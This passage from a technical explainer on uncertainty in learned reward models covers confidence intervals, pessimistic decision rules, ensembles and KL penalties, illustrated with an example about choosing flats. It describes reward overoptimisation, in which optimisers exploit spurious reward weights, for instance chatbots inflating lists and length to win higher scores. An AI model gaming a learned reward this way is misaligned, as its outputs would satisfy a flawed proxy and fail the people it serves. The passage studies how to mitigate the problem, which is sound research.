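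Answers can also change within a single interview. *How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?* (Johnson and Orme, 1996) reanalysed 21 commercial surveys with 8 to 20 questions per person. Later answers were at least as reliable as earlier ones, although people spent about 12 seconds on the last questions and 35 on the first. But brand lost about 20% of its importance relative to price between the first and second halves. The loss was about 25% when surveys began with the choice questions and 5% to 10% when people had already done another preference exercise.

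Johnson and Orme think people become better shoppers with practice, but they don't know whether the early or the late answers are closer to real purchases. With 100 answers from one person, we couldn't even detect a 20% change in the weight on rent between the early and late answers, which would be only 0.16. If we fitted the first and last 50 comparisons of flats separately, the difference between the two weights on an irrelevant feature would have a standard error of at least 0.47.

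### Confidence intervals for reward models

Statisticians have recently started to develop such intervals for the reward models behind chatbots. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) allows some people to be more consistent than others. It gives everyone the same reward weights but multiplies the margin by a factor that depends on characteristics such as age and familiarity with language models. The method alternates between updating the weights and updating the factor, then calculates standard errors from the Fisher information for both.

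In simulations with only five unknown values, the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 96% of the time, as they should. But their average length was 2.5 with 200 comparisons and 1.3 with 600, while the true values were between 0.25 and 0.5. The intervals were therefore usually too wide to show even whether a weight was positive.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, using 2,048 features from a language model. Two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472. The interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, which included zero, so the researchers called the comparison a tie. For two cocktail recipes, the interval ran from 0.384 to 2.708, so the first recipe was significantly better.

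These intervals are doubtful because the variance of the difference is calculated by adding the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that the answers come from different language models. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so their errors are not independent. If two flats differ only by one unit of daylight, any error in the weight on rent cancels out, and the standard error of the difference is that of the weight on daylight, 0.24. The variance of the estimated margin from the section on choosing pairs, $d^\top \mathcal{I}^{-1} d$, accounts for the shared weights.

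Adding the two variances makes the intervals too wide whenever the errors in the two rewards are positively correlated, as they often will be for similar answers, so some of the ties may be real differences.

Other intervals in the same study are probably too narrow. For example, the increase in consistency for people aged 55 to 64 over the baseline group is estimated at 0.283, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. The calculation treats all 42,306 comparisons as independent, although they come from only 1,500 people. A few unusually careful people in one age group could shift the estimate by much more than the interval suggests.

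All of this assumes that people choose according to a logistic curve and a weighted sum of features. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) avoids that assumption when comparing language models. It first uses any suitable prediction method to estimate how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. It then corrects these estimates using people's actual choices, giving more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to be included in the data. For example, if the method predicts that people will prefer a model 60% of the time but they choose it 65% of the time, the correction adds five points. The confidence intervals are valid in large samples under weak assumptions, but they apply to overall scores for language models, not to the weights on features such as length or tone.

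## How should a system act on weights that are uncertain?

Treating learned weights as true and picking the option with the highest learned reward works less well than one might expect, because an option can rank first either by being good or by having features whose weights are too high.

Suppose we use the weights from 100 answers to rank 100 random flats. By the large-sample formula, the top flat has a learned reward about 3.1 units above that of an average flat, but its true reward is only 1.9 units above. With the true weights, we would have found a flat 2.4 units better than average. The learned reward is right on average for a flat picked at random, so the 1.2-unit overestimate comes entirely from choosing the maximum. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

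With 10,000 flats to choose from, the excess grows to about 1.8, but the top flat's true reward also rises, to 3.0. Searching more flats still helps here because real flats vary no more in storey than in floor area.

### When a feature can be pushed far

An architect designing a flat has more freedom than someone choosing one from a list. Suppose storey has the largest spurious weight, 0.48, and the architect can either put the flat five units higher or make it two units larger, but not both. One unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two random flats. The learned reward rises by 5 × 0.48 = 2.4 for the higher flat and by 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 for the larger one. The architect therefore builds higher, gaining nothing and forgoing a real improvement of 2.0.

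The error in the weight on storey is the same as before, but the architect multiplies it by five. In general, the error in the learned advantage of an option $x$ over a reference option $v$ is $(\hat w - w)^\top(x-v)$, which grows in proportion to the distance between $x$ and $v$. If the architect could change all 17 irrelevant features by five units, each in the direction its weight favours, the learned reward would rise by about 16 units without making the flat any better. The spinning robot arm in the experiments by Tien and colleagues was a similar case.

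### Judging each option by its worst case

Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic rule. We first collect all the weights that are compatible with the answers into a confidence set, which contains every $w'$ with

$$\sqrt{(\hat w - w')^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat w - w')} \le f$$

where $f$ comes from their bound on the estimation error, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the set finite in directions without data. We then score each option by the lowest reward that any weights in the set give it, and choose the option with the highest score:

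$$\min_{w'} \; w'^\top(x-v) \;=\; \hat w^\top(x-v) \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(x-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-v)}$$

The second term penalizes differences from the reference that the comparisons rarely covered. For a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation, $x$ is the average of the features the policy produces.

Without the reference $v$, the rule would penalise every flat for features they all share, such as the city, because comparisons cannot reveal the weights on those features. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference.

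For a single weight, the rule amounts to subtracting a multiple of its standard error. The next table applies this to the architect's choice.

| How we score the change | Five units higher | Two units larger |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2.0 |
| Learned weight | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Minus 1.96 standard errors | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Minus 3.02 standard errors | −1.1 | 0.3 |
| Minus 5.6 standard errors | −4.1 | −1.1 |

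Subtracting 1.96 standard errors is enough to reverse the decision. It leaves only 0.1 of the 2.4 for storey, but 0.9 of the 2.0 for floor area. (If floor area had the smaller standard error of an irrelevant feature, 0.23 instead of 0.28, about 1.1 would remain.)

However, 1.96 is the right number for a weight chosen in advance, and the architect is looking for the most promising of 20. The Bonferroni threshold of 3.02 allows for this if only one feature can change. A 95% confidence set for every combination of weights at once, the kind Zhu and colleagues use, extends 5.6 standard errors in each direction. With that set and 100 answers, neither change would look better than leaving the flat alone, and enlarging it would look better only after about 250 answers. Zhu and colleagues' explicit bound is even wider, at about 20 for the flats, so in practice we would have to set $f$ by other means.

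### Why pessimism can succeed where the plain estimate fails

Suppose the true weights are in the confidence set. The chosen option is then at least as good as its score, and its score is at least that of the truly best option $x^*$. The score of the best option falls short of its true reward by at most twice its penalty, once for the error in the estimate and once for the subtraction. The loss from using the pessimistic rule is therefore at most

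$$2f\,\sqrt{(x^*-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x^*-v)}$$

The square root measures coverage, and the guarantee is useful only if the data cover the difference between the best option and the reference reasonably well. The formula does not depend on how well the data cover the bad options. The plain estimate lacks this protection, because an error can make an option that the data hardly cover score highest.

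Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which this happens however much data we collect. In a version about flats, each flat has two yes-or-no features: a busy street, with a true weight of −1, and a balcony, with a weight of 0.1.

| Flat | Busy street | Balcony | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

The person compares flats 2 and 3 once, and flats 1 and 2 in the other $n-1$ pairs. There is a 27% chance that they pick the flat on the busy street when comparing flats 2 and 3. Maximum likelihood then gives the busy street a positive weight, as large as the software allows, and the plain rule chooses flat 1 or 2, either of which is at least 1.0 worse than flat 4. More comparisons of flats 1 and 2 only improve the estimate of the balcony's weight, so the average loss stays above 0.1 for every $n$.

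A single answer about the street leaves its weight very uncertain, so the pessimistic rule gives flats 1 and 2 a large penalty. Flat 4 differs from flat 3 only in the balcony, which the data cover well, and the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the covariance-weighted error of the estimate fell as expected, but the pessimistic choices improved while those based on the estimate alone did not.

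The example depends on a very uneven set of pairs. If the feature differences vary in every direction, as with the random flats, the plain rule also approaches the best choice as the number of answers grows. But Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic rule's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor among problems with a given level of coverage.

### Averaging over the plausible weights

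We could average each option's reward over the posterior distribution instead of preparing for the worst. With a linear reward, this gives the same choice as using the posterior mean of the weights, so uncertainty affects the choice only by shrinking the weights. In the section on pooling, the weight of 0.48 on storey shrank to 0.08 when people's weights varied little, which makes building five units higher worth only 0.4. When people's weights varied a lot, building five units higher is still worth 2.0, and the architect would be undecided at best.

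Averaging makes sense for a company that builds thousands of flats for different people, because its errors partly cancel. Someone who buys one flat may care more about avoiding a bad outcome. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user choose a compromise:

$$\max_\pi\;\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1-\eta)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

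Here $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the performance of policy $\pi$ if $R$ is the true reward, and $R$ varies over the posterior. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% if $\alpha$ is 0.95. $\eta$ ranges from 0 for full caution to 1 for plain averaging.

For the architect, with no prior information about the weights, the average over the worst 5% is about 0 for the higher flat and 0.8 for the larger one. Their ordinary averages are 2.4 and 2.0. The architect therefore enlarges the flat unless $\eta$ is above about two thirds.

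Brown and colleagues illustrate the method with a factory whose ageing machines may cause damage. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the possible costs have a long tail that gets worse as a machine ages. They drew 2,000 possible rewards and defined the worst case as the worst 1%. Plain averaging led to a policy of never replacing parts. The most cautious policy always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate settings greatly improved the worst outcomes and made the average only slightly worse.

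In a second example, an agent had to cross a grid after seeing one demonstration that stayed on white cells, which did not show how bad the red cells were. The policy from plain averaging took a shortcut through the red cells. The cautious policy avoided them when Brown and colleagues measured performance relative to the demonstrator, but crossed one when they measured absolute performance, because some plausible rewards also penalized white cells heavily. The cautious choice therefore depends on what performance is compared with, as it does with Zhu and colleagues' reference.

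Both examples are small, and neither uses comparisons, although the method works with any posterior over rewards. The original version also requires knowing how actions change the situation. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous control tasks where this is unknown.

### Ensembles of reward models

Computing a posterior for a large neural network is hard, so researchers often train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

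The researchers used a larger reward model in place of human judges and reversed 25% of its judgements to imitate human disagreement. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. With a single reward model, the true quality of the chosen answer eventually fell as the number of answers grew. Using the minimum or the variance penalty prevented this, but using the average did not. All three methods gave final results up to about 75% better than those of a single model.

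When Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the scores instead, the two cautious ensembles reduced the problem without eliminating it.

Ensembles help only if their members have different errors. For the flats, five fits with different seeds would all return the same weights, including the 0.48 on storey, because the log-likelihood has a single peak. To get different weights, each member would have to be fitted to a different sample of the answers.

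Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a similar problem in language models. They trained 25 reward models per task from five starting networks, each trained with a different seed. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different starting networks disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles with different starting networks worked better than ensembles that shared one. On a summarisation task, the answers they chose beat the original language model's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles that shared a starting network and 85% for a single reward model.

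All members of an ensemble shared some errors. When a chatbot was trained on an ensemble's helpfulness scores, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members' scores differ on close decisions but extrapolate in the same way far from the data, where optimisation leads.

They also point out that the minimum of the members' scores can be meaningless, because comparisons don't determine each member's additive constant. They solved this by pushing the rewards in each training pair to sum to roughly zero.

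*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a learned reward could train a new agent from scratch. In a small two-room grid, the agent that had gathered the data did well, but some new agents trained on the same reward earned almost nothing. The first agent had rarely visited the outer room, so the reward there was largely arbitrary. When the reward came from an ensemble of five models, each trained on its own sample of the data, every new agent did at least as well as the first. In a simulated running task, training the first agent for longer improved that agent but made new agents worse, probably because the comparisons then contained few examples of bad movement.

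Training several large models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes variants that need less, such as an ensemble whose members share most of their network, or a single model made by averaging the members' parameters.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Chatbot developers usually also penalise departures from the original model. They maximise the learned reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution of answers differs from the old one. The policy that maximises this quantity multiplies the original probability of each answer $x$ by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}$.

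For normally distributed flats and $\beta = 0.5$, this would raise the average storey by 0.48 units and the average floor area by 1.0. The spurious weight still has an effect, but a much smaller one than when the architect could move storey by five units. Zhu and colleagues see such penalties as a practical approximation to pessimism, because they keep behaviour within the range that the data cover.

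The penalty applies even in directions where the learned reward is reliable, so it also holds back changes that we have good reason to make. It works best combined with other methods. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent true quality from falling, which noticeably reduced performance, while a cautious ensemble needed only 0.01.

### Asking before acting

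If the plausible weights disagree about what to do, we can ask another question. The architect could have the person compare the flat that is five units higher with the one that is two units larger. The learned weights predict a 60% chance of choosing the higher flat, but the true chance is 12%. Each time the person chooses the larger flat, the odds that the storey weight is zero rather than 0.48 rise by a factor of 2.2, so three such choices raise them more than tenfold. We don't need to ask about weights that cannot change the decision.

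The reward-repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues uses questions of this kind to compare the best policy under the current reward with the reference policy. They show that the method's total loss during learning has the same kind of limit as that of an earlier method, which searches for the most uncertain pair of policies. The result requires that both policies could still be optimal given the answers so far, and that the difference between them is almost as uncertain as that of any other such pair.

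### From errors in the reward to losses in behaviour

Lukas Fluri and his co-authors argued in 2024 that low training error does not guarantee low regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy. For example, a reward model might be exactly right about every flat except one in 10,000, which it overrates by 10 units. Its average error would be 0.001, and hardly any test would reveal the problem, but an exhaustive search for the best flat would return the overrated one.

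*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect for policies with a divergence penalty. The exponential factor gives extra weight to errors where the reward is high. Lowering $\beta$ therefore increases the reward if the model is accurate but also makes its errors more harmful, so the best $\beta$ depends on how well the model has learned.

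Bounds on regret usually multiply the error in the reward or value estimates by a factor for the data's coverage. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds regret by a constant times the error in the estimated long-term value of actions. The constant grows with the square root of how much more often the best policy visits a situation than the situation appears in the data. It also grows at least tenfold when the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, which extends the planning horizon from about ten steps to 100.

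Only errors in the estimated differences between available options affect the choice. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use this to compare two ways of learning from numerical ratings, fitting the ratings themselves or fitting the differences between them. If someone rates all flats higher on a sunny day, their mood distorts a fit to the ratings but cancels out when the differences are used. But for linear rewards, taking differences can make the estimates noisier, so neither method is always better.

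In practice, a reward model's accuracy can be a weak predictor of how much it improves a language model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between accuracy and true improvement was below 0.4 and in some cases negative. A modified accuracy measure, which ignores mistakes about answers scored below the language model's current average, usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation was also below 0.4.

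One reason is that this kind of training changes the probability of an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. An overrated answer that the model almost never gives therefore has little effect during limited training, though an exhaustive search would find it. Some errors even help. If a common answer has a true reward of 0.8 and a rare one has 1, training on the true reward can get stuck on the common answer for a long time. Wrongly giving the common answer a low reward avoids this. The same error in the weights can be harmless or disastrous depending on how the system searches.

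### The price of caution and its limits

Caution can also lead us to reject real improvements. Suppose the person could move to a flat with two more units of daylight for half a unit more rent. The true gain is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, but after 100 answers its standard error is about 0.5. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives about −0.4, so a cautious person stays. If their present flat is damp and noisy, staying is not a safe choice. Brown and colleagues mention the similar case of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

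Confidence sets also fail if they are too narrow. With the small-sample corrections, the largest spurious weight is typically 0.73, while software reports a standard error of about 0.30. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors leaves a weight of about 0.14, so five extra units of storey would still seem to be worth 0.7.

Eisenstein and colleagues note that confidence sets of this kind cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons. They do not protect against a wrong model of how people choose or a missing feature. After 10,000 comparisons, even the pessimistic rule would add about 1.3 units of reward for five extra units of photos, because the spurious weight of 0.3 on photos persists. A landlord could therefore raise a flat's score by hiring a photographer.
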